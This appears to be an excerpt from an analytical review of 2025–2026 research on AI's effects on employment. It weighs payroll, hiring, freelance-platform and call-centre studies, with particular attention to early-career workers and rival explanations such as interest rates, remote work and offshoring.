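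Gains in one group can also hide losses in another. In an analysis for the Pew Research Center, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) found that men's employment had grown faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, mostly because of workers without a bachelor's degree. An average for these occupations would hide that difference, whatever its cause.

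This delay between an effect and the evidence for it is a central concern of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the UN published on 1 July 2026. The panel, which covers the economy as one of seven areas in the report, warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late for policymakers to act on it. Employment records are an example, since Humlum and Vestergaard's newest data were 15 months old when they published their revision in March 2026.

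### What the 2026 data added

The most recent national figures still show no clear effect of AI on overall employment. The Budget Lab at Yale regularly updates its analysis, and its 14 October 2026 update again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The first Yale study covered less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The update came almost four years after the release, when agents were doing a good deal of programming, so it is much better evidence about current AI.

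McCrory reached a similar conclusion in a July essay, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarises for Fortune in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was roughly one job opening for every unemployed person, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades. With newer data, McCrory again found that unemployment had not risen faster in the jobs whose tasks Claude often automates. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027.

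He attributes this to AI's very uneven abilities. No occupation in the US government's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and complex work still needs someone who can direct the AI and notice its mistakes. According to *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he also pointed out that job postings for software engineers had been recovering since May 2025, faster than the average for other jobs. He conceded that young people were finding it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, but thought there was too little evidence to blame AI for all of that difficulty. The US labour market had cooled more since 2022 than in any other period without a recession, and a market with little hiring is hardest on people looking for their first job.

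The unemployment data are more persuasive than the explanation. An occupation can lose many jobs even if AI never takes over all of its tasks, for example if ten translators can do the work of twenty. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an optimistic version of that explanation, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. For all of them to keep their jobs, demand for their work would also have to grow about tenfold.

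The claim in Lichtenberg's headline that McCrory explained why Amodei was wrong goes too far. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in 2030, so an unemployment rate of 4.2% in June 2026 rules out only the fastest version of the forecast. It does count against any claim that AI was already replacing office workers on that scale. Anthropic has no obvious commercial reason to favour either view, since it benefits both when people believe its product is powerful and when they believe it is harmless.

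Other American studies have mostly similar findings on the number of jobs. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 4.05% between 2019 and 2024, while employment in less exposed ones fell, according to CFO Dive. That period includes the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT's release, so the figures are weak evidence of AI's effect.

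The evidence on pay is less settled. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations using data on actual Claude use and estimated that real wage growth had fallen by 6.7% in the most exposed ones since 2023, with no detectable change in employment. It put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. For service workers, it estimated a fall of 24.3%, which seems too large for AI to have caused so soon. Still, a firm that benefits from AI could hold down pay instead of cutting staff, and this would not show up in a study that only counts jobs.

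### The case that an effect has begun

The strongest recent challenge to the finding of no effect concerns people whom employers never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. That number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

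These figures are compatible with everything in the Yale and Anthropic studies. Total employment grew by 3.7 million, so a count of all jobs looks healthy. The white-collar share of jobs fell from about 21% to 20% over three and a half years, which alone would move a dissimilarity index by only about one point.

Unemployment figures could miss it too. A graduate who can't find an office job may work in a shop, return to university or stop looking, and none of these counts as unemployment. Those who do count as unemployed often have no previous job, so the survey can't assign them to an exposed occupation. SIEPR adds that human resources executives see AI's effects more in roles being merged and hires not being made.

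AI's share of the 1.5 million is much harder to establish. The shortfall is about 4.5% of the projected total. If something else, such as an ageing population, had slowed white-collar employment growth by about 0.65 percentage points a year since 2019, it would explain the whole gap. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a projection, but it began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Interest rates were also rising, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, both of which the researchers mention as explanations. AI is a more plausible explanation for why the gap has lasted than for why it began.

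*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper from September, offers more direct evidence of harm, though only for new graduates. It compares them by how exposed their college majors are to AI. For the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

In the same month, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, reported no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted as unemployed people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, which raised the recent graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points.

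Both papers can be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers graduates of all subjects. If a tenth of graduates come from the most exposed majors, a fall of 5 percentage points in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only half a point, and a household survey could easily miss that. Many of the affected graduates may also have found worse jobs, which would reduce their earnings without raising unemployment.

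American data on firms' use of AI could help show which of the two explanations for the missing jobs is right. If AI is responsible, white-collar hiring should have slowed most at the firms that use it heavily. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for this pattern in Denmark and found that early-career employment had also fallen in exposed occupations there, but no faster at firms that had adopted chatbots. This is evidence against AI as the main cause in Denmark up to the end of 2024. Nobody has yet published the same comparison for the period in which firms began to use agents.

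## Payroll and hiring data on early-career workers

Bengio and colleagues base their finding about early-career workers on three papers. One follows young people through American payroll records, another compares British firms with more and less exposure to AI, and the third compares US firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't, up to early 2025. In all three, junior employment has fallen behind where exposure or adoption is high. Economists still disagree about how large the gap is and how much of it AI explains.

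Bengio and colleagues give writing as their example, but they have no evidence for it by age. Software development or customer support would have been a safer example, since the payroll study found declines for young workers in both.

### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms that employ over 26 million Americans. The study follows a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. The latest revision, from August 2026, covers January 2021 to June 2026.

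Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. This left young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

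Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, so the shortfall is only about 1% of the sample's total jobs. Total employment could easily stay flat despite a gap this size.

The gap comes from hiring rather than layoffs. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay has hardly diverged, but the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

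Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks from those where they mostly work with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of use that automates tasks is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, and almost no difference for those over 40. Use that assists people has no such association for the young workers and a slightly positive one for those over 40. This is better evidence for an AI effect than the gap itself, because there is no obvious reason for a hiring slump to vary with how people use Claude.

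In the states that use Claude most, employment among young people in the most exposed group fell by about 19%, more than in states that use it less. The high-use states presumably also have the most technology and finance jobs, so this comparison adds less evidence.

The study's sample doesn't fully represent the country, because the ADP clients in it are larger than most firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and the researchers fill some of the gaps from a worker's other records. The raw data are confidential, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis, though they can download results by occupation.

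### The 13%, 16% and 19% figures

Each version of the payroll study has had a larger headline number than the one before.

| Data up to | Headline decline | Adjusted for shocks to each firm? | Simple gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | Yes | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | Yes | not given |
| June 2026 | 19% | No | 19% |

On a constant measure, the gap grew by four percentage points in eleven months, from 15% to 19%. The headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19% show a six-point increase, but they mix two different measures.

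The change of measure matters because the adjusted estimate has become weaker. For the 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations, then repeated the original analysis with the same limits on firm size. The table converts their results to percentages.

| Workers aged 22–25 | August 2025 release | Same method, data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth of occupations | −11% (p = 0.02) | −5% (p = 0.26) |
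| Second most exposed fifth | −10% (p = 0.02) | −12% (p = 0.02) |

A p-value of 0.26 means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The 11% is lower than the 13% in the abstract of the original *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*.

The decline in the second group has held up well. But if AI were the whole cause, the most exposed group should have declined more, and its estimated decline is smaller. The estimates are imprecise, so the true order could be reversed, and with looser limits on firm size the most exposed group shows a significant decline of about 7%. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a note on the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede that this sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

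### What firm-by-time fixed effects remove

The adjustment for shocks to each firm works by comparing jobs inside the same firm in the same month. In simplified form, the model is

$$\log E[y_{fqt}] = \alpha_{fq} + \beta_{ft} + \gamma_{qt}$$

where $y_{fqt}$ is the number of young workers at firm $f$ in exposure group $q$ in month $t$, and $E$ means the expected value. The term $\alpha_{fq}$ allows for each firm's usual mix of jobs. The firm-by-time fixed effect, $\beta_{ft}$, absorbs anything that changes all of a firm's young employment by the same proportion in a given month. What remains is $\gamma_{qt}$, the change in each exposure group relative to the least exposed one.

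Suppose a bank employs 100 young analysts and 100 young security guards. After a bad year it cuts both groups by 10%, and it cuts another ten analysts because AI has made them unnecessary. It now has 80 analysts and 90 guards. The fixed effect absorbs the 10% cut shared by both groups, so the model estimates that analyst employment fell 11% relative to guard employment. A study that compared the bank's analysts with guards at a thriving shopping centre would also attribute the analyst jobs lost to the bad year to AI.

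The method can't control for a shock that affects some jobs in a firm more than others. If the bank had moved ten analyst posts to Poland instead of using AI, it would have the same 80 analysts and 90 guards, and the model would produce the same estimate. Remote work or a tax change that makes programmers more expensive could bias the estimate in the same way. Like other difference-in-differences methods, it also can't detect an effect of AI that is the same for both groups.

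### American firms that recruit people to bring in AI

Exposure scores don't show which firms use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, measure adoption more directly by identifying firms that advertise for a "GenAI integrator", a worker who builds generative AI into the firm's own work. They search job advertisements for keywords, then use a language model to check whether each one is for such a role. Their data come from Revelio Labs, which collects LinkedIn résumés and job postings, and an algorithm classifies each position as junior or senior.

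The October 2025 version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's paper was the last before the International AI Safety Report 2026's evidence cut-off. It covers nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. The results below come from the May 2026 version, which covers about 65 million workers at just over 280,000 firms. By March 2025, 10,433 of those firms had advertised for an integrator. These firms make up 3.7% of the total but have about 16% of the jobs.

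From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms. Starting in the first quarter of 2023, it fell at adopters relative to other firms, and the gap reached about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than elsewhere. Most of the junior decline came from lower hiring. Juniors at adopters also became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

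Hosseini and Lichtinger then add firm-by-time fixed effects to compare juniors with seniors in the same firm, and again find a decline of about 9%. This removes any shock that affects both groups equally, but a hiring freeze can affect juniors more. For example, if 30% of a firm's juniors and 10% of its seniors leave or move up each year, a year without hiring reduces the number of juniors by a much larger share. The comparison would then show a decline in juniors relative to seniors even if AI had nothing to do with the freeze.

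They address this problem fairly well. They also allow for separate trends for juniors and seniors in each industry, so a hiring freeze could explain the result only if it were worse at adopters than at other firms in the same industry. They find no sign that junior jobs at adopters respond unusually strongly to changes in monetary policy. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to hire fewer juniors may be more likely to recruit an integrator.

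The timing is also odd, because few firms can have automated much junior work by March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. They can't test this directly, and they note that the decline could prove temporary if firms expected too much. When they instead measure from each firm's first integrator advertisement, the decline begins about two quarters later and reaches 8% after eight quarters. That timing is more plausible, but the data end in early 2025, so only the earliest adopters have eight quarters of results.

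Some firms in the comparison group surely use AI without advertising for an integrator, which would make the measured effect too small. In Denmark, by contrast, early-career employment fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, perhaps partly because giving staff a chatbot is a much smaller step than recruiting someone to redesign the work.

### British firms with exposed staff

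Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, conducted the British study and described it to Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. He scores each occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could do in half the time, and each firm by the average score across its workers. He then compares firms with high and low scores before and after ChatGPT's release, using LinkedIn profiles and job postings from 2021 to 2025.

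PoliticsHome reports that, in the original 2025 paper, employment at highly exposed firms fell by 4.5% and the number of junior posts by 5.8%. If 40% of the staff at these firms were junior, the number of other staff must have fallen by about 3.6%. In the American studies, by contrast, employment of older or senior workers did not fall. Bengio and colleagues mention the slowdown in hiring but not the fall in total employment at exposed firms.

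The 4.5% estimate can't control for firm-by-time fixed effects, because they would absorb the change that Klein Teeselink wants to measure. It therefore relies on the assumption that more and less exposed firms would otherwise have followed parallel trends. They did so before ChatGPT, but a consultancy and a supermarket might react differently to a weak economy. The declines are concentrated in high-wage firms and occupations. Pay also fell in exposed occupations, unlike base pay in the ADP data.

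In the interview with Singh, the economist Klein Teeselink suggests that firms may be hiring less because they don't know whether they will need people in a few years. Klein Teeselink doesn't claim that the study shows automation.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and offshoring

The payroll study drew criticism as soon as it came out. Its critics include the Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet (Fortune, 2026), who pointed to interest rates, which started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by controlling for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still grew by 17.8 points less than in the least exposed fifth, compared with 17.9 points without the control. The measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from changes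 in monetary policy before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, such as construction, so it may miss the effect of expensive borrowing on software firms. But the gap has kept widening since rates peaked, which is hard to explain if they were the main cause.

Over-hiring and a tax change may explain some of the fall in junior programming jobs, but they can't explain much of the wider pattern among young workers. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022 and then cut back. For the tax years 2022 to 2024, American firms also had to spread deductions for software development over several years instead of taking them at once, which made programmers more expensive in the short run. A July 2025 law restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States, but the gap for young workers has widened further since then. Both explanations also apply mainly to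 technology. When the Stanford economists leave out all computer occupations, their estimate for young workers barely changes, and when they leave out technology firms, it shrinks only slightly.

Declines that began before ChatGPT are a more serious problem. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, measured relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It peaked around mid-2020, returned to its old level by November 2022, and has since fallen about 17 points further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if this were only a return to normal, the fall should have stopped at the 2018–2019 level.

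That argument is reasonable, but the speed of the decline also gives the sceptics some support. The relative decline was 13 points in about 29 months, or 0.45 points a month, and then 17 points in the next 43 months, or 0.40 a month, so it didn't accelerate after ChatGPT's release. If AI explains the later part, its effect must have begun at about the time the effect of the pandemic boom's end faded, and must have been about as large. This is possible, but a single longer-running cause would also fit.

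Offshoring is harder to rule out. City AM's *London workers most exposed to AI jobs cull* lists it among the structural changes that have made job markets tougher in advanced economies, and Oliver Nash of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) named it alongside economic uncertainty and weaker hiring after the pandemic. The payroll study includes only an indirect test. Among jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, employment of young workers also grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. These jobs are hard to move abroad, so offshoring can't be the only cause. The test provides little evidence about junior programmers and analysts, whose work is much easier to move.

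### Remote work and education

Remote work has become one of the main rival explanations in 2026. Beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so firms whose staff work from home may have less reason to hire beginners. Jobs that people can do from home are often the most exposed to AI, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Using Revelio data, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and the falling share of juniors among new hires largely disappeared once they allowed for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran almost the same analysis on ADP data and found that the link with remote work shrank while the link with AI grew. By 2025, an increase of one standard deviation in AI exposure was associated with a junior share 1.5 percentage points lower than in 2019. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Brynjolfsson and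 colleagues define juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use Revelio's seniority labels.

This also matters for the study of AI integrators, which uses Revelio's data and labels. Other research suggests that firms that took up remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If remote work also reduces junior hiring, it could explain some of the 9% decline at adopters. Comparing juniors and seniors in the same firm wouldn't remove this effect, because remote work would affect the juniors more.

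Controlling for education reduces the payroll estimate most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people now in their early twenties. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 points to 9. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is no longer statistically different from zero.

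Controlling for education lowers the estimate from 18 points to 9. If AI is good at what people learn at university, this control removes part of AI's own effect. If graduates have had a bad few years for other reasons, the lower figure is closer to the truth. Exposed jobs with few graduates have also declined, so education isn't the whole explanation. The 18 points are probably best treated as an upper estimate of AI's contribution.

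### Results from other data and other countries

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked the ADP sample against the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau, for 2022 to 2024. The table shows the growth in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus the growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Sector | ADP | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
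| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |

The two sources agree well on private office work. In schools, hospitals and government, the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing far better than their peers. Some of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents, and without weights the overall gap is 5 points instead of 2. Even so, 19% is a poor estimate for the whole American economy. Some of the young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may have found similar work elsewhere, such as in small new firms, which the sample hardly covers.

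In its summary of the debate, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that two other American studies reached different results. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that early-career hiring fell in AI-exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, although some of the trends may have started earlier. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, using data to 2024, found that employment grew in more exposed sectors. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a sector's total employment can grow while it hires fewer beginners.

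Sweden provides some of the best evidence outside the United States because its registers cover the whole population. Lodefalk (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs had fallen by 5.5% relative to other jobs at the same employers, while employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3%. The decline for young workers is much smaller than 19%, but close to the lower within-firm estimates for the United States. ProMarket reports that nearly all of the adjustment came from reduced hiring, and that the change in separations was only about a quarter as large, even though Swedish redundancy rules protect longer-serving staff and would leave young workers to bear most of any layoffs.

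In the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, juniors' share of new hires is 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level, according to British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*. Declines across such different economies probably have a common cause, but it could be AI, remote work or the end of the pandemic boom, since each affected all four countries.

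Studies of job advertisements cover more countries but usually can't separate workers by age. King's College London (2026) reports that Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of postings in 39 countries and found an average decline of 6.1% in postings for occupations with many exposed tasks. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) estimates that British postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5% lower than they would have been if hiring had followed its earlier pattern. Both results fit a fall in demand for exposed work, but postings don't directly measure hiring, since firms sometimes advertise posts they don't fill.

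### Why AI might affect beginners first

AI helped beginners most in the customer-support study, yet employers seem to want fewer of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain this with a model in which AI takes over some junior tasks, speeds up others, and lets juniors do some work that used to need a senior.

Suppose a junior lawyer's job consists of ten equal tasks. AI takes over four and makes the lawyer 25% faster at the other six. The firm then needs 6 / 1.25 = 4.8 tasks' worth of junior time, less than half of what it needed before. Unless the firm wins more business, its juniors stay fully employed only if they take over senior work. Job advertisements suggest that this isn't happening much. At firms that have adopted AI, tasks that AI can do have become less common in junior postings since 2023, but Hosseini and Lichtinger find no measurable movement of senior tasks into those postings.

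Another explanation distinguishes *codified* knowledge, which people can write down and teach (such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language), from *tacit* knowledge, which comes from practice (such as knowing when a client is about to leave). Language models learn from text, so they should be better at codified knowledge, which is also most of what a new graduate has to offer.

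Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model rate how much 7,514 job titles rely on codified and tacit knowledge. Since 2022, young people's employment has grown more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment has grown faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. The pattern for young people is no longer statistically significant when the researchers control for education, so the codified-knowledge rating may largely measure how many graduates a job employs. The pattern for older workers still holds with that control.

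There is also a simpler reason that doesn't depend on what AI can do. Laying off an experienced employee costs money and loses know-how, whereas not replacing a junior who leaves costs little at first. Any employer who expects to need less labour, or isn't sure, will start by hiring fewer people, and people in their early twenties depend most on being hired. Young workers could therefore be an early sign of what will happen to others, but the same pattern could also appear after any shock that made firms cautious. The gap in the ADP data has widened for three and a half years, which is a long time for firms to remain cautious, but AI has also kept improving, so their uncertainty may not have gone away.

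### The later supply of experienced staff

Junior jobs also train people. In the interview with Singh, Klein Teeselink says young workers do tedious tasks for modest pay in exchange for gaining expertise. If AI does those tasks, firms have less reason to offer those jobs, even if they will still need experts later.

Hiring fewer juniors would shrink the supply of experts slowly, and the loss would be hard to reverse. Suppose a profession has 10,000 experienced people, of whom 500 retire each year. It hires 1,000 juniors a year, and half of them become experienced after five years, which keeps the experienced group at 10,000. If firms cut junior hiring by a fifth, the group stays that size for five years. Then 400 people join it each year instead of 500. After ten years at that rate, it has 9,000 members, and a firm that then decides to train more juniors has to wait another five years for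 the results.

A single firm has little reason to prevent this, because rivals can hire away the juniors it pays to train. A smaller intake might be enough if AI reduces the number of experts firms need or helps beginners learn faster. The rise in promotions at American firms that adopted AI could be an early sign that juniors are moving up sooner, but it is far too small to make up for the fall in hiring.

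## Freelance platforms, single occupations and announced layoffs

An employer who wants fewer junior staff usually waits for people to leave, so the change appears slowly in payroll records. But a client can stop buying blog posts from a freelancer after the next one, without dismissing anyone or paying severance. "There is little friction in this marketplace," Xiang Hui, who studies freelance work, said in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023).

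Hui and colleagues note in an article for Brookings that freelance tasks are also easier to separate from other work, whereas an ordinary job bundles many tasks together. If AI takes over writing product descriptions, a firm whose marketing employee spent four hours a week on them can use that time for other work, while a freelancer who wrote nothing else loses the whole job.

### Writers on Upwork after ChatGPT

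Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the January 2022 to April 2023 work histories of about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest online freelance platforms. They used difference-in-differences to compare writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the second group.

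The 2% is probably much too low because of how the researchers handled months without work. They used a transformation that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also accepts zeros. Suppose 120 of 1,000 writers get one job each in a normal month, and later only 108 do, a 10% fall in jobs. The transformation scores one job as 0.88 and no job as zero, so the average score falls from 0.106 to 0.095, a drop of about 0.01, which looks like 1%.

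The earnings figure has the same problem, but the same paper has other figures that mostly avoid it. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by about 10%, and writers who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these declines mean the total number of jobs fell by roughly 14% (0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86).

Illustrators and designers saw a similar decline at a different time, after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. Their jobs fell by 2.1% and their earnings by 5.2% on the same measure, so a coincidence in the market for writing could not explain both results. Good reviews and a strong record did not protect freelancers, and the most successful may even have lost more. Hui and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped weaker freelancers catch up, or that clients saved most by replacing expensive ones.

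The researchers saw only profiles that were active in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had already closed an account. They also couldn't see work outside Upwork. ChatGPT may also have affected the comparison group, since it can help with programming and many other services. The estimated loss for writers is too small if ChatGPT reduced demand for those services, and too large if it increased demand.

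### Which freelance work shrank and which grew

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, studied client demand rather than freelancers' earnings. They grouped more than 3 million job postings from a large platform, dated January 2021 to September 2023, into 116 kinds of work. GPT-4o labelled each kind by whether a language model could replace the freelancer, help the freelancer or do neither, and the researchers corrected labels they disagreed with. The final labels were "replace" for 12 kinds, "help" for 59 and "neither" for 45, which served as the comparison group.

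Postings for replaceable work fell by 25% relative to the comparison group. In absolute terms they fell by 7%, so the comparison group must have grown by about 24% (0.93 / 1.24 = 0.75). Most of the estimated loss is therefore growth that writers and translators missed, and that part of the estimate assumes their work would have grown as fast as the rest.

| Kind of work | Estimated change in postings |
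|---|---|
| "About Us" pages for websites | −59% |
| Writing about property for sale or rent | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Machine learning | +24% |
| AI chatbots | +179% |

The decline was mostly in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Clients seem to have stopped buying small pieces of text while still hiring people for longer projects. The growth did little for most of the people who lost work, since a translator can't quickly become a machine learning engineer. Postings for work that AI could assist showed no significant change overall, but those for novices fell. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that firms' own junior staff, now more productive with AI, may have needed less outside help.

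Other studies had similar results for writing but not for programming. *AI and Jobs* (2023) found that clients filled fewer jobs in business writing and more in fields where AI mainly made freelancers more productive. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists web development among the fields that gained. But the same review describes another study in which postings fell by 21% for software and web development and by 30% for writing. That study used manual-intensive work as its comparison group, which may explain part of the disagreement.

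The newest platform study, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), comes from OpenAI and Upwork and compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients post on Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit a simple pattern of substitution, meaning they either lost share on Upwork and were relatively common in ChatGPT, or gained share on Upwork and were relatively rare in ChatGPT. Roughly half would fit if ChatGPT use and changes in Upwork share were unrelated.

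The pattern doesn't explain some changes well, including the one in web development. Its share of Upwork's postings fell by two percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, more than any other category's, though web development accounted for under 0.5% of the ChatGPT conversations sampled. Clients may be building websites with coding agents or other specialised tools instead of a chatbot. But coding agents can write mobile apps too, and mobile development's share rose by 2.3 points over the same period.

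Clients also offered about 52% more for fixed-price projects related to AI than for other projects in the same category and month. Chin and colleagues think these projects may be worth more because they combine more kinds of work, but they present their results as descriptive, not causal. Both companies would benefit if clients believed that AI and freelancers work well together.

### How far the freelance results apply to employees

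Hui and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to ordinary employment, where contracts last longer and firms have stronger reasons to keep skilled workers. The Danish study of chatbot users supports their warning. It found no significant effect on the earnings or hours of journalists or marketing staff through December 2024, more than a year after the data in the two main freelance studies end.

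A fall in freelance work can help keep employment inside firms steady. If a marketing department uses AI to write articles it used to buy from freelancers, its own staff stay busy and only the freelancers lose work. Freelance markets are a better guide to which tasks AI can replace than to how many employees will lose their jobs. Firms may cut outside purchases first and reconsider their own staffing later, but none of these studies follows the same firms through both steps.

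### Call centres

Call centres employ regular staff to do work that chatbots can partly do, and their headcount has started to fall. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show headcount lower than a year earlier, and the most recent of these falls was the steepest.

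The decline started in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work before ChatGPT, but has since stalled or fallen while the other work has kept growing. That makes a general slump an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out causes specific to customer service, such as better websites and apps that spare people a call.

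AI could plausibly account for a fall of this size. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant let workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. If every call centre made that gain and the number of issues stayed the same, call centres would need 13% fewer workers, since 1 / 1.15 = 0.87. A fall of 5.3% would fit partial adoption, or full adoption with some growth in demand.

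Of the people who leave call centres in middle-income countries for another job, only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These figures come from Revelio Labs, which builds its data partly from online profiles and may therefore undercount people who leave office work altogether.

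In the Philippines, one of the main suppliers of call-centre work, the contact-centre and business-process segment added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7%, and now employs 1.68 million, according to industry association figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Global call-centre employment could still be falling, because work may be moving to the Philippines from more expensive countries. The segment also includes back-office work that Revelio may not count as call-centre work.

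AI could encourage that move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when language barriers fall. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. A Filipino agent with an AI assistant could take calls that once needed a native speaker of another language, so AI might reduce the number of agents worldwide while adding jobs in Manila.

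JC Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the Straits Times article, notes that Philippine hiring might have been stronger without AI. The industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but this is weak evidence of harm because the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, far above the recent rate. The new one requires about 4%. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also be holding back investment.

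### What young mathematicians expect

The call-centre figures count jobs already lost, but the available evidence on mathematicians concerns losses that people fear. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of those asked, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

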